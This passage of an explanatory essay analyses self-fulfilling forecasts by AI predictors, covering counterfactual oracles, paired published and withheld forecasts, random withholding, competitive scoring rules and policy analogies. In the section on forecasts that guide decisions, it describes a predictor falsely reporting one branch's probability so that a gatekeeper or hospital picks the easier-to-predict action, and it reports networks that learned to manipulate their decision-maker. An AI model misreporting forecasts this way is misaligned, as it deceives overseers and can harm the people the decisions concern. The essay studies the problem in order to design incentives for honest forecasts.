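Their compromise is to replace the oracle with a much simpler one that always gives the same probabilities. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but somebody has to pick the probabilities. In the training-run example, the if-ignored forecast is 0.15 if the replacement always gives 0.1, 0.5 if it always gives 0.5, and 0.85 if it always gives 0.9.

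All these premises also get further from reality as predictors become more common. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends imagining that no AI predictors exist or that people ignore all of them. When few companies use AI forecasts, imagining this changes little about the world. Once developers rely on forecasts to buy chips, hire staff and prepare for negotiations, a world without them differs in many ways unrelated to a question about one agreement. The records of how people behaved without predictors also get older. The 0.15 in the table of four meanings is a forecast of this kind, and the more the predictor had already influenced developers, the less anyone could learn from that number about developers now.

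### Asking about published answers instead

The Scientist AI programme now avoids assuming that the answer is ignored. Fornasiere and colleagues estimate the reaction curve using only questions whose premise is that people receive a forecast, so when the Scaffold publishes one of these forecasts, the corresponding premise becomes true.

The programme also doesn't need random erasure to keep the Predictor honest, because consequence-invariant training already prevents it from being rewarded for the outcomes of its published answers.

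The 2026 design can still compare publication with silence, but silence means a visible "noprediction", which gives the refusal baseline of 0.30. To get 0.35, the Scaffold would need a further question, such as one about a technical fault that erased the answer at random, and would have to specify what developers knew about the fault.

### Is the number any use once somebody reads it?

Heitzig objects to the whole approach. Anyone who reads a forecast that assumes nobody reads it knows the assumption is false, and knew it when they asked, since they intended to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, he argues, the forecast "describes the wrong world". Armstrong had conceded something similar in *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. He wrote that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to us, because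 it is about a world "that we don't inhabit".

In the example, publishing 0.35 as an ordinary forecast lowers the probability of signing to 0.275. The label might prevent this if everybody took it to mean that they should carry on as before, but careful readers could lower the probability further. A developer who understands the label may reason that 0.35 leaves out everybody's reaction, that the reaction will lower it to 0.275, that others will work this out too, and so on. If all developers reason this way, the probability falls to 0.2.

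The objection is weaker for readers who don't affect the outcome. Suppose a small pension fund asks how likely the agreement is and tells nobody the answer. The developers never see it, so 0.35 is the right number for the fund to use. This is the private prediction that Grunberg and Modigliani described in 1954. Heitzig's argument applies when the people whose behaviour is being forecast read the forecast or hear about it.

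The best defence of making such forecasts public is that they still work as a baseline. Measuring how much a forecast influences an event requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Compared with a baseline of 0.35, publishing 0.8 raises the probability of signing by 45 percentage points, publishing 0.2 lowers it by 15, and refusing lowers it by 5. Someone deciding whether to publish at all would want to know this. Heitzig's method also starts from a baseline, but he uses the probability after a refusal, because a refusal is a report the system could actually give.

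The baseline depends on what the if-ignored forecast assumes. If it assumes that nobody acts on the answer, the baseline is 0.35, and publishing 0.2 makes the agreement 15 percentage points less likely. If it assumes that no such predictor exists, the baseline is 0.15, and publishing the same forecast makes the agreement 5 points more likely. Two auditors with the same facts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the forecast helped or hurt the agreement.

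### Epidemic forecasts that assume no response

A forecast that assumes it will be ignored is most obviously useful as a warning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want the predictions to turn out false. Epidemiologists have published forecasts of roughly this kind for years, including some famous ones.

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no control measures and people didn't change their behaviour. The report called this scenario unlikely. It also estimated that moderate measures would roughly halve the deaths, and recommended much stricter ones. The British government announced a national lockdown a week later. By the end of the year the United Kingdom had recorded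 fewer than 100,000 deaths from the disease, and critics were citing the 510,000 as a failed prediction.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar experience with Ebola. In September 2014, its researchers estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 without further intervention or changes in behaviour. Correcting for unreported cases raised the estimate to 1.4 million, the number that made the headlines. The same study estimated that the epidemic would start to die out if about 70 per cent of patients received care in conditions that limited transmission. By 20 January, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, far fewer than the forecast of 550,000, which is the fair comparison because neither figure corrects for unreported cases.

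Both numbers were forecasts for an epidemic without a response. Nobody could observe such an epidemic, so the outcomes don't show whether the models were right or wrong.

The difference can't all be credited to the reports. The Imperial estimate assumed that nobody would respond to the disease, which goes much further than assuming that nobody would read the report. Without the report, people would still have seen hospitals filling up and other countries locking down, and many would have stayed at home. Similarly, a week before the 1.4 million figure came out, the United States had announced that it was sending about 3,000 troops to help fight Ebola. Measuring what either report changed would have required a forecast of what governments and the public would do without it, and neither team published one.

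## Paired forecasts, with and without publication

A paired forecast supplies the comparison that both epidemic reports lacked. It gives two probabilities for the same event, the published probability if the operators publish the report and the withheld probability if they don't. The difference between them is the declared effect, the estimated change in the event's probability from publishing the report.

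### Three valid pairs

The withheld probability doesn't depend on what the report contains, because nobody reads it. This probability has a single right value once the designer has specified why the operators don't publish. Suppose a random draw withholds the report, everybody knows the draw was random, and developers have no other forecaster to consult. The withheld probability for the training-run question is then 0.35. If the operators visibly refuse instead, it is 0.30.

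The designer also has to specify whether the system still publishes related forecasts, since developers could infer the missing number from them.

The published probability has to be right after people have read it, so it can take any of the self-consistent values. With random withholding, the question has three valid pairs:

- (0.2, 0.35), with a declared effect of −0.15
- (0.5, 0.35), with a declared effect of +0.15
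- (0.8, 0.35), with a declared effect of +0.45

All three are truthful. A developer who reads (0.8, 0.35) learns that the report makes an agreement much more likely, which 0.8 alone would have concealed. But the developer doesn't learn that another truthful report would have made it less likely, and reporting the pair doesn't settle which of these influences the predictor will have.

Some questions have only one valid pair. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies, the company that would make 6 without a published prediction has the pair (10.5, 6). When the prediction changes, investors react by less than the full change, so no other published figure would come true.

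### Readers react to the declared effect

Developers who see (0.8, 0.35) may not behave like developers who see only 0.8. Some might resent the forecast's influence and resist it. Others might take 0.35 to be the "real" number and plan around it, ignoring the 0.8.

The published probability therefore has to be self-consistent for the whole pair. If G(p, r) is the probability of signing after the system publishes the pair (p, r), the condition is:

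- G(p, r) = p, with r fixed at the withheld probability

Suppose developers' resistance lowers the probability of signing by a fixed fraction k of the declared effect, so that G(p, 0.35) = g(p) − k(p − 0.35). If k is one-fifth, publishing (0.8, 0.35) brings the probability of signing to 0.71, nine percentage points below the forecast of 0.8. The valid pairs change as follows.

| Resistance | Valid published probabilities | Declared effects |
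|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | −0.15, +0.15, +0.45 |
| One-fifth of the declared effect | 0.24, 0.54, 0.67 | −0.11, +0.19, +0.32 |
| Half of the declared effect | 0.275 | −0.075 |

Once the resistance exceeds two-fifths of the declared effect, only the pessimistic pair is left. Disclosure could therefore reduce the number of answers available to the predictor, though nobody has measured how people respond to a forecast that includes an estimate of its own influence. Disclosure could also increase support for the agreement, since campaigners might well publicize a declared effect of +0.45.

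The Scaffold can find the valid pairs by getting the withheld probability from one query and then running the usual grid search for p. But the queries have to describe publishing a pair, and as with ranges, the Predictor has hardly any past reactions to such forecasts to learn from.

### The gatekeeper's position

A gatekeeper is the person or system that decides whether to publish a forecast. In the Scientist AI design, the gatekeeper is the Scaffold. Its harm rule already uses a paired forecast of the designated harm, but not of the event in the question.

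The gatekeeper reads the pair while both branches are still possible. For the blackout warning, the forecast probability of a blackout is 0.06 if the warning is published and 0.10 if it is withheld, so a gatekeeper who wants fewer blackouts can see that publishing is better. If the gatekeeper withholds the warning anyway, the 0.10 forecast applies to what happens next. So Heitzig's complaint that a forecast nobody is supposed to read describes the wrong world doesn't apply at this stage.

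Comparing the paired forecasts only works if the forecast without publication assumes what the gatekeeper will do when it withholds. A gatekeeper that withholds by visibly returning "noprediction" should compare 0.2 with 0.30, not 0.35. If it withholds selectively, the forecast without publication also has to account for what developers will infer when it withholds.

The gatekeeper must also not pass on what it has read. A program can keep the forecasts confidential fairly well, but a minister who reads (0.2, 0.35), withholds the report and then telephones the developers creates a third situation, which neither forecast covers.

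The public sees the two forecasts only after publication, when the one that assumes the answer is withheld no longer applies. An investor betting on the agreement should use 0.8 and ignore 0.35. People can still use the 0.35 to object that the operators have intervened in a negotiation, but by then the intervention has happened.

Operators could address that objection in advance by promising to withhold any report whose declared effect is too large. A limit of 10 points would block all three pairs for the training-run question and still allow the blackout warning. A limit of 20 points would block only (0.8, 0.35). Although this limit seems neutral, it rules out the optimistic forecast because the probability without publication happens to be closer to the pessimistic one.

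### Checking the branch that didn't happen

Each question produces only one outcome, either with the report published or with it withheld. If the operators publish every report, they never observe what happens without one, so they cannot test the probabilities forecast for that case. If they withhold only the reports that look harmful, the withheld cases are a biased sample.

The remedy is to withhold some reports at random. Random withholding can also be used to train a counterfactual oracle, but here the withheld cases are needed only to check the forecasts.

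Suppose the draw withholds 5 per cent of reports. Collecting 100 withheld cases then takes about 2,000 questions. If the predictor gave a withheld probability of 0.35 in all 100 cases, the standard error of the observed frequency is:

- √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.048

Of a hundred events forecast at 0.35, about 35 should happen, and anything from 26 to 44 would be unsurprising. With that margin of roughly nine percentage points either way, the test would probably detect the error if the true probability was 0.20, but not if it was 0.30.

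The other 1,900 cases give a much more precise estimate for the published branch, to within about two points if the published probability is 0.2. Almost all the uncertainty about the declared effect comes from the withheld cases, so an average effect of −15 points would be detectable, but one of −5 points would not. Estimating the withheld probability to within five points takes about 350 withheld cases, or 7,000 questions. Estimating it to within one point takes about 175,000 questions.

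Real forecasts differ from question to question, which makes the test weaker. An auditor can compare the average withheld probability with the share of events that happened, but overestimates on some questions may cancel underestimates on others.

Medicine has enough cases to compare forecasts properly with and without publication. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study risk scores that help doctors decide whom to treat. An accurate score leads doctors to treat patients at risk, which prevents illness, so anyone who updates the score from the resulting records will underestimate the risk. The researchers propose a holdout set of randomly chosen patients who get ordinary care without a score.

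Their main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, which aspirin can help prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best holdout size at 10,271, or 2.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 8,103 to 12,438. They didn't have the original patient data, so the calculation relies partly on synthetic data. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout group, because doctors presumably had reasons for not treating them. Similarly, developers who ignore a forecast may do so because the talks have collapsed.

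The holdout set keeps scores accurate for everybody else, but doctors allocate aspirin less well to the women in it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives are usually worse because they give the whole population inaccurate scores. The same trade-off applies to forecasts about AI. Withholding the blackout warning 5 per cent of the time would raise the average risk by 0.2 percentage points. Operators could exempt warnings from the draw, but then they could not test the withheld probabilities for warnings.

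The bigger obstacle is that there are too few AI questions. If a predictor received 20 important reflexive questions about AI a year, a 5 per cent draw would withhold one report a year, and collecting 100 cases would take a century. Withholding half of the reports would give the same precision on the declared effect after about 330 questions, but that would still take more than 16 years, and the operators would have replaced the predictor many times by then.

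Adding easier questions about chip prices or product launches would increase the sample but show little about international agreements. The cases also wouldn't be independent. A single technical breakthrough could change the outcomes of dozens of questions at once, so 100 related cases may contain far less information than 100 independent ones.

Random withholding can also change how developers interpret silence. If the draw withholds 5 per cent of reports and the gatekeeper deliberately withholds 10 per cent of the rest, about a third of all silences are random. Unless the operators label the random ones, developers will react to each silence as if it could be either kind, and the 0.35 for a known random draw will no longer be right.

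### When a forecast guides the decision it is about

Even with plenty of data, a predictor rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to misreport the pair of forecasts. The gatekeeper uses the pair to choose a branch, and only the forecast for that branch is scored. The predictor can score higher by steering the gatekeeper towards whichever branch is easier to predict.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates the problem with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which a decision-maker chooses between two actions and wants a good outcome. Suppose the decision-maker is a gatekeeper, and the probability of a good outcome is 0.5 if they publish a report and 0.25 if they withhold it. If the predictor is honest, the gatekeeper publishes, and the predictor's expected score under the logarithmic rule (the logarithm of the probability it gave to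 what happened) is −0.69. If it falsely claims that the probability under publication is only 0.2, the gatekeeper withholds the report, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody discovers that the claim was false, because the gatekeeper never publishes the report.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single predictor, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a decision-maker who picks whichever action looks best gets the best one. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good.

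Hudson also describes an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90 per cent chance of dying under ordinary care and a 20 per cent chance with extra care. A predictor asked for both probabilities scores best by answering honestly for ordinary care and claiming that extra care would be even deadlier. The unit then withholds the extra care, and most of the patients die, as predicted. The predictor's expected squared error is 0.09 with this strategy and 0.16 if it answers both questions honestly.

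### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others. For the action that the decision-maker takes, predictor i receives:

- its own score − the average score of the other predictors

If the decision-maker takes an action with a more predictable outcome, every forecaster's own score improves and the gains cancel out. A forecaster can then come out ahead only by predicting the outcome of the action taken more accurately than the others.

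The theorem has these conditions:

- There are at least two predictors, and all of them know the true probabilities for every action.
- The underlying score is symmetric and strictly proper.
- For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast that any predictor gave, and then takes the action that looks best.
- The actions and outcomes are finite in number, and the decision-maker can rank all the possible forecasts consistently and without ties.

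In every equilibrium, where no predictor could gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker then takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson proves that any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this must have the same competitive form, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

The hospital exposes false pessimism by believing the most favourable forecast. Suppose both predictors tell the hospital that extra care would leave a 95 per cent chance of death. If one of them switches to the honest 20 per cent, the hospital provides the extra care. The honest predictor's expected squared error is then 0.16 and its rival's is 0.72, so the honest predictor wins. False optimism fails too, because if both predictors exaggerate the benefits of an action, either can beat the other by giving the honest number without changing the hospital's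 choice.

Hudson tested the scoring on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A separate, randomly initialised network set the true probabilities. Hudson designed the training so that the predictors could learn from their influence on the decision-maker, the condition most likely to produce manipulation.

Without competition, the predictors became very accurate about the action taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further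 than simply removing the incentive for it.

The experiment is a weaker test of the theorem than it looks, because the theorem's main result is about a decision-maker who always takes the best action. The experiment's decision-maker instead chose at random, with better actions more likely but every action possible. Any forecast could therefore be scored, which encourages honesty in all of them.

### Does the result apply to publication?

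Hudson's model doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that the outcome depends on the action and not on the forecasts. If the action is publishing the report, the probability of signing also depends on which number the report contains. Hudson notes a similar gap with a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor could still nudge the diner towards ordering something cheap by predicting a disappointing meal.

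The theorem applies if each possible report counts as a separate action, because the probability that follows each action then doesn't depend on what the predictors say privately. For the training-run question, and setting aside reactions to the declared effect, the gatekeeper could publish 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, or withhold at random. These actions lead to probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.35 respectively. But the theorem guarantees that the gatekeeper gets the outcome it prefers, so competition moves the choice from the predictors to the gatekeeper, who will publish 0.8 if it favours the agreement and 0.2 if it opposes it.

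Someone also has to decide which reports go on the menu. If it included every number from 0 to 1, a gatekeeper who favoured the agreement would publish 1, even though that forecast is false. Limiting the menu to self-consistent reports requires honest forecasts about reports that the gatekeeper will never publish. The theorem offers only a weak guarantee for those forecasts, because predictors do equally well whether or not they make them honestly.

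The same weakness affects the declared effect. In the blackout example, the gatekeeper publishes, so competition leads forecasters to report the 6 per cent honestly, but the 10 per cent forecast for withholding is never scored. Competition still limits the error in that forecast, because a rival could forecast just below 6 per cent for withholding, cause the gatekeeper to withhold, and win if that forecast was closer to the truth. With squared error, this keeps the forecast for withholding between 6 and 14 per cent. The declared effect could therefore be anything from zero to −8 points when the true effect is −4.

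Hudson shows that a decision-maker can create a strict incentive for honest forecasts about more actions by sometimes choosing an action at random. The random draw needs to include only actions the decision-maker would be willing to take. For a gatekeeper, this again means withholding some forecasts at random. The possibility of a draw can motivate honesty even on a question that comes up only once, although a single outcome still can't show whether the forecast was right.

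A pair of forecasts about signing may also leave out what should decide the matter, such as the risk of an accident. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends the competition between predictors to the choice of outcomes. One predictor proposes a short list of outcomes to distinguish, and another earns a reward if dividing them more finely would change the decision. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a model trained this way revealed an average of about 35 pixels per image, and a judge still identified more than 98.5 per cent of the digits. When this method is also used to obtain forecasts, it has the same limits as the earlier result, because it requires predictors with the same beliefs and only weakly encourages honesty about actions not taken.

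Two copies of one model are the natural choice because they would share the same beliefs, unlike predictors from rival companies, but they would also share the same mistakes. If both copies believe the probability of an agreement is 0.35 if the forecast is withheld, when it is really 0.25, neither expects to gain by correcting the other.

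## How decision-makers can use several forecasts

A list or range gives several probabilities for one event, but its reader usually has one decision to make. How they should use the probabilities depends on whether that decision could change them. A small country can treat the forecasts for the training-run agreement as uncertainty about the outcome, but a large government can't, because its next actions will help determine which forecast comes true.

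### A reader too small to change the outcome

Suppose a small country with no major AI developers is considering building a verification body, whose inspectors would check that companies keep to the limit on training runs. The body is worth 10 if the developers sign the agreement and −4 if they don't, in whatever units the country uses to compare options. The country could instead adopt domestic rules, which are worth 2 either way. The developers won't notice which option it chooses.

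If the probability of signing is p, the expected payoff of the verification body is:

- 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

This is better than domestic rules when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If there were only one forecast, the country could choose by checking whether that forecast was above or below 0.43, but the training-run question has self-consistent forecasts on both sides.

| Probability of signing | Payoff of the body | Payoff of domestic rules | Regret from the body | Regret from domestic rules |
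|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 2 | 0 | 5.2 |

Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the country chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. The lowest is −1.2 for the body and 2 for domestic rules, so the country adopts domestic rules.

Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available at the same probability. Under the minimax-regret rule, the country takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 3.2 for the body and 5.2 for domestic rules, so the country builds the body.

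The worst-case rule suits a country that must avoid a bad result. The possible gain has almost no effect on the choice. If signing made the body worth 20 instead of 10, the country would still adopt domestic rules, and it would build the body only if the payoff exceeded 26. Minimax regret suits an official who expects to be held responsible later for missing the better option. With two options like these, it is equivalent to acting on the midpoint between the lowest and highest forecasts, which is 0.5 here.

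A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody takes can change the decision. Suppose the country could also buy computing capacity for its own companies, which pays 7 if there is no agreement and −3 if there is one. When the probability of an agreement is 0.8, this option has a regret of 8.2, so the country won't choose it. But when the probability is 0.2, its expected payoff is 5, which raises the regret from building the body to 6.2. The country now chooses domestic rules, whose largest regret is still 5.2.

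In the original example, the middle forecast of 0.5 doesn't affect the decision under either rule. Expected payoffs change linearly with the probability, so only the lowest and highest forecasts matter. This is useful because readers' combined reaction to a list of forecasts can produce a probability that isn't on it, and any value between 0.2 and 0.8 would leave both decisions unchanged.

Both rules also ignore what the country knows about which forecast is more likely to hold. If it thinks there is more than a 38 per cent chance that expectations will settle at 0.8 instead of 0.2, the average probability is above 0.43 and building the body has the higher expected payoff. If it has no idea, it may be able to hedge by spending 62 per cent of the money on a smaller body and the rest on domestic rules. This would limit the largest regret to about 2.0 if the payoffs scale with the spending.

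All of this assumes that the country's decision is independent of everyone else's. If a hundred small countries read the same set of forecasts and apply the same rule, developers will notice the combined effect.

### When the decision moves the curve

For a large government, the same choice can change the forecasts themselves. Suppose developers would see its verification body as a sign that the agreement was serious, so that building it would raise the whole reaction curve by 0.05. The self-consistent forecasts would then change from {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} to {0.3, 0.45, 0.9}.

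The two stable forecasts rise by 0.10, twice as much as the curve, because each developer also responds to the others' higher expectations. The tipping point falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Expectations that start at the pessimistic forecast now have to rise by only 0.15 to reach the tipping point, instead of 0.30.

A government that saw only the original set would undervalue the body. The body's expected payoff is now 0.2 at the lower stable forecast and 8.6 at the upper one, compared with −1.2 and 7.2 in the original set. Domestic rules are still the better choice under the worst-case rule, but the most the government could lose by building the body instead has fallen from 3.2 to 1.8.

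A list that leaves the government's action unspecified can be even less helpful. Suppose the Predictor expects the government to build the body if and only if the published forecast is at least 3/7. The self-consistent forecasts are then 0.2, 0.45 and 0.9. All three are truthful, but 0.2 assumes that the government doesn't build the body and the other two assume that it does. This list doesn't show that building the body in the pessimistic case would raise the forecast from 0.2 to 0.3. The government needs a separate list for each action it is considering.

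The Predictor also has to treat the action as an intervention, just as it treats the release of a forecast. Otherwise it might infer from the body's existence that talks were going well, and its forecast would be too high for a government thinking of building one when talks were going badly.

When the government has a set of self-consistent forecasts for each action, the forecasts are partly a list of outcomes it can help bring about. It can't get 0.8 just by choosing it, but it can look for ways to move expectations past the tipping point. To do that, it needs to know which forecasts are stable, where the tipping point is and which measures shift the curve.

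A temporary measure can have a lasting effect. Suppose a diplomatic campaign raises the curve by 0.12 while it runs. Starting from 0.2, successive forecasts would be 0.32, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.50 and 0.62. If the government stops the campaign at 0.62, expectations keep rising towards 0.8 along the original curve, but if it stops at 0.44, they fall back to 0.2. The government couldn't plan this from the three original forecasts without the curve.

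Caution can also be self-fulfilling for a large government. If it follows the worst-case rule and adopts domestic rules, developers may conclude that it has given up on the agreement. If that lowers the curve by 0.05, the set becomes {0.1, 0.55, 0.7}. The worst-case rule treats the pessimistic forecast as bad luck to guard against, when the government's own caution has made it worse. (The payoffs also leave out whatever the agreement itself is worth, which a government with this much influence ought to count.)

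A leading AI company may have even more influence, since its own signature is part of the event being forecast. It needs one forecast of how likely the other companies are to sign if it publicly commits first, and another if it waits.

### Acting, abstaining or waiting

Some decisions allow a third choice, which is to wait or pass the matter to somebody else. Heitzig's three-way harm check relies on the upper probability, which is the highest probability of harm in the range. In a simple version with one threshold, the decision-maker would:

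- act if the upper probability of harm is below the threshold
- abstain if even the lower probability is above it
- defer if the threshold falls inside the range

A company with a threshold of 1 per cent would release a model if the range was 0.2 to 0.8 per cent and withhold it if the range was 1.5 to 4 per cent. If the range was 0.4 to 3 per cent, the company would gather more evidence or ask a person to decide.

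The upper probability depends on which of Heitzig's two versions produced the range. In the bank-run example, the self-consistent forecasts were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the refusal baseline is 0.2 and readers' reactions don't overshoot, the minimal range is 0.1 to 0.2, while the even-handed range is 0.1 to 0.9. A supervisor who prepares emergency loans whenever the upper probability exceeds 0.5 would do nothing after seeing the minimal range. But a rumour might still push expectations past the tipping point of 0.6, so the even-handed version seems safer for checking for harm.

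The small country could use the same method to decide whether to build its verification body, counting a failed agreement as the harm. Building is worthwhile if the probability of failure is below 4/7, or about 0.57. The forecasts in the set range from 0.2 to 0.8, on both sides of that threshold, so the country should wait if it can. Suppose waiting a year lowers its payoff by 1 and shows which forecast people's expectations have settled on. Its largest regret is then 1 if it waits, 3.2 if it builds now and 5.2 if it adopts domestic rules now.

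A large government also moves the curve by waiting. If developers see it hesitate and the curve falls by 0.02, the set of self-consistent forecasts becomes {0.16, 0.52, 0.76}. The Predictor would have to provide these forecasts too before the government could tell whether waiting was worthwhile.

### Policies that react to forecasts

If a decision-maker promises to react to a forecast, there may be no self-consistent forecast, as with the government whose threshold was 0.5. Suppose the risk of a serious AI accident next year is 5 per cent if development continues and 1 per cent if it pauses, and a regulator will order a pause whenever the published forecast exceeds 3 per cent. A forecast above 3 per cent would trigger the pause and lower the risk to 1 per cent, while any other forecast would leave the risk at 5 per cent.

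Economists met this problem in monetary policy. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, study a central bank that sets interest rates based on private inflation forecasts. Under strict targeting, the bank always acts to keep those forecasts at its target. Bernanke and Woodford show that this policy is typically incompatible with any rational-expectations equilibrium, in which people's expectations are correct on average given what they know.

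Intuitively, the policy would destroy the information it relies on. If it worked, private forecasters would predict 2 per cent inflation whatever was happening in the economy. The bank couldn't learn anything from a forecast that never changed, so it wouldn't know which interest rate would keep inflation at 2 per cent.

Looser rules based on forecasts can have the opposite problem, because they make multiple equilibria particularly likely. Bernanke and Woodford conclude that private forecasts may be useful to a central bank, but that it ultimately needs its own explicit model of the economy.

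A regulator can ask for a forecast that assumes a particular policy, so that the answer doesn't depend on how the regulator responds to it. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes a similar approach for AI companies, in which several AI evaluators would have read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. They would forecast the probability of specific disasters if current or planned research continued. A high enough probability would trigger a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

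In the accident example, the evaluators would report 5 per cent, and the regulator's pause wouldn't make that forecast wrong. But the condition needs careful wording, since companies might change their plans to avoid a pause. Abaluck would welcome such changes if they made companies more cautious, though "planned research" would then depend partly on the forecast. One of his worked examples, which is much more specific, is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 by June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards.

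Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of each regulatory option's effects are in principle more relevant to the decision. He still prefers forecasts of continued development as a trigger, because forecasts of the options' effects depend heavily on the details of the regulation. A regulator would learn from the forecasts he prefers that it needed to act, but not which option to choose.

Market prices are harder to make conditional. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, describe a board that uses the company's share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose a replacement adds 10 to the company's value, and the board wants one whenever the company would be worth less than 50 under the current chief executive. A company worth 45 under its current chief executive then trades at 55, because investors expect a replacement. A company worth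 55 whose chief executive will stay also trades at 55, so the board can't tell from that price whether to make a replacement.

The board can tell them apart only if it has information of its own. Its estimate has to be within half the gain from a replacement, which is 5 in this example, of the truth. If the estimate is barely that precise, there are also equilibria in which the board replaces too many chief executives. If it is less precise, the board can't carry out its preferred policy in any equilibrium. With poor enough information there is no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading.

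Investors in this model know the company's value perfectly, apart from luck that nobody can foresee. Even so, the board can't replace its own analysts with the market price. Similarly, a government that received only one unconditional forecast from a very good predictor would need some independent knowledge to work out how much of a reassuring forecast was due to the predictor expecting the government to act.

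Bond and colleagues discuss one remedy, a separate market on whether the board will intervene. If the share price is 55 and traders are nearly certain of a replacement, the company must be worth about 45 without one. A government could similarly ask the Predictor how likely the government itself is to act or, preferably, what will happen if it doesn't.

Acting on market prices can also discourage the people who make them informative. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, a preliminary draft by Bond and Goldstein (2009), models how a government that learns from prices might weaken speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. If a trader bets that an AI accident will happen and the regulator responds to the price by preventing the accident, the trader loses the bet despite having been right about the danger.

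### Pandemic scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave health officials several conditional forecasts at once. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it ran 16 rounds of projections and released 14. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

Almost every round had four scenarios in a two-by-two grid. One axis might be whether a new variant had low or high transmissibility, and the other whether regulators authorised childhood vaccines. Officials could therefore compare results with and without an intervention under both assumptions about the virus.

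*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) distinguishes between projections that fail because the scenario doesn't happen and those that fail because the model is wrong about what follows if it does. Of the assumptions that the scenarios varied, 19 had enough data to check, and for 14 of those the real value fell between the two that the designers had chosen. But unexpected variants made the scenarios out of date in half of the released rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began.

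The evaluators tested the models only on the weeks before an unexpected variant took over and on the scenarios closest to what happened. The combined projection's 95 per cent intervals contained about 79 per cent of outcomes, compared with roughly 40 per cent for a typical individual model. Its error scores were 39 to 58 per cent lower than those of a simple model in which current levels continued, but about 1.4 to 2 times as high as those of forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use more recent data.

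The combined projection was worse at predicting changes of direction. It correctly identified whether numbers would rise, fall or stay flat 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It predicted only 24 per cent of the increases, which are when officials most need a warning. During the Delta wave it got the wave's timing and size wrong, although the scenarios had covered the variant's true transmissibility. The evaluators think one reason may be that people changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer.

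US officials drew directly on two rounds of the results when they decided to recommend updated boosters for a wide age range from September 2022. A decision like that depends on the difference between the scenarios with and without the boosters, but the evaluation didn't test whether that difference was right. The difference is harder to check than whether one scenario matched events, because nobody could observe the same autumn without the recommendation.

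### Scenarios at central banks

Central banks have also turned to scenarios. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarise his recommendations as using more scenarios, giving less prominence to the central forecast and retiring the fan chart, which shows bands of uncertainty around a forecast. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements study of 25 central banks, found that about a quarter of them published scenarios before the pandemic and about 45 per cent did in 2025.

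In April 2026, with the Iran war making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 per cent at the end of the year and then fell to just below the 2 per cent target (Reuters, 2026). The other two had more persistent energy shocks and larger second-round effects, which are further rises in wages and prices in response to the initial rises.

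The scenarios let policymakers explain how they would react. investingLive (2026) reported that Swati Dhingra thought interest rates were already high enough that they would not need to rise in the middle scenario. Sarah Breeden said that the Bank would have to move quickly, and possibly forcefully, if a prolonged conflict produced strong second-round effects. Businesses could plan for both cases without the Bank having to commit to either.

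But Alan Taylor, another member of the committee that sets interest rates, thinks scenarios can't replace a central forecast. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) notes that Bank staff put the energy prices in the most severe scenario at roughly the 95th percentile, while those in the other two scenarios were much closer to the middle of the distribution. A business that gave all three equal weight would have worried too much about the worst one. He suggests giving the public some guidance on probabilities, partly because people may wrongly take the middle scenario as the central one.

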